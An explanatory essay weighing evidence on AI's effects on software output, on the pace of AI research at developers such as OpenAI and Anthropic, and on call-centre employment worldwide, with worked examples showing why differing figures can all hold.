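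Demirer and colleagues think the people who review, test and publish code have become the bottleneck. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for everything else. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those four days become 1.4 and the whole job takes 7.4, so the team can publish about 35% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could publish only about 67% more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms, where AI agents sped up coding but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Its data came from inside companies, which helps because Demirer and colleagues could count only public projects.

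The number of software releases can rise without people getting more use out of software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

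So METR's slowdown, He and colleagues' doubling and Demirer and colleagues' 30% can all be right. METR timed people working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025. He and colleagues counted pull requests (proposed code changes) at a company keen on AI, over a longer period and with much better tools by the end. They found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could have been due to chance. Releases come after pull requests, so a smaller gain in releases doesn't contradict a larger one in pull requests. An employer deciding whether to buy AI tools should care most about the last stage it can measure.

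### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI developers make similar claims about their own work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its research. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to lead, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

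Even a precise figure is hard to check from outside. Suppose a developer reports that its agents completed 50% of the research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 25% in March. An outsider could read how the developer defined these figures, but couldn't see the tasks, check who judged them complete or rerun the failures. The mix of tasks could also have changed. If agents complete 80% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run but only 20% of difficult coding jobs, an equal mix gives an overall rate of 50%. With three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate rises to 65% even though the agents haven't improved. Staff might also have started giving the agents harder work, in which case the reported rise would understate the improvement.

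Doubling the success rate doesn't double the speed of research either. Suppose tasks of this kind take up half of a researcher's time, and checking the results takes no time. If AI completed 25% of them, it would save 12.5% of the researcher's time, making the work about 1.14 times as fast. Completing 50% would make it about 1.33 times as fast. Time spent checking would reduce both speedups.

METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic is better evidence about a developer's research because outsiders conducted it. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that this estimate applies to well-defined tasks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration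 to AI assistance. It notes that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much of which readers can't see.

A smaller experiment would be easier for outsiders to repeat. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could keep tasks that suited AI out of the experiment. But everyone also had AI, so the pilot measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one on one task, not the benefit of using AI over working without it.

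### Is AI replacing call-centre workers?

Call centres seem an obvious place to look for job losses, because chatbots can answer customers directly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls in the previous 62.

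Yet the industry reports growth in the Philippines, one of its main centres. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

Both figures can be correct, because call-centre jobs can grow in the Philippines while falling worldwide. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak (an invented number), a 5.3% fall would be a net loss of 530,000 jobs. The Philippines could add 60,000 while the rest of the world lost 590,000. The figures also cover different periods and kinds of work, and they come from a company that sells workforce data and an industry association that wants to attract clients.

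Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites official counts showing that the number of American customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, also about 3.7%. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that advertisements for such jobs are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while job advertisements overall are above theirs. AI could explain these declines, but some of the jobs may have moved abroad, where labour is cheaper. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes rapid growth in overseas call centres.

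Moving work abroad explains the fall in rich countries better than it explains the fall in the worldwide total. If a company replaces 100 workers in Ohio with 100 in Manila, the total stays the same. Revelio Labs also found that in middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general recession would probably have hurt both. AI is therefore a serious candidate for the cause, but older kinds of automation or a drop in calls could also have affected call centres alone.

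### What would show that AI was the cause?

Measuring AI's effect on employment means comparing the number of jobs with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Employment can grow even while AI is replacing people, if it would otherwise have grown faster. It can also stay the same after a large gain in productivity. Punongbayan cites a study in which customer-support staff resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI's help. A company with 1,000 such workers could then handle the same number of problems with about 870. But if lower prices brought in 15% more work, it would still need all 1,000.

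The most convincing evidence would come from many call-centre companies that introduced AI at different times, ideally in a random order. Researchers would need each company's headcount, number of calls and use of AI for several years, including some before it adopted AI. AI would be the likely cause of job losses if headcounts followed similar paths before adoption, fell at each company soon after it adopted AI, and fell furthest where AI took the most calls. Researchers would also have to count jobs that moved to contractors or other countries.

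The evidence is thinner for the wider economy. According to Punongbayan, a June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. An August study from Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The Stanford researchers call their results descriptive, not proof of a cause. Both findings can be true, because a hiring slump among young workers in some occupations could easily be too small to show up in national totals. Anyone who counted only layoffs would also miss it.

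A company's own explanation isn't enough to show that AI caused its job cuts. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, and many cost-cutting plans have several parts. TP, a large call-centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through what Revelio Labs describes as an AI and cost-reduction programme. Without a breakdown, an outsider can't tell how much of the saving would come from AI.
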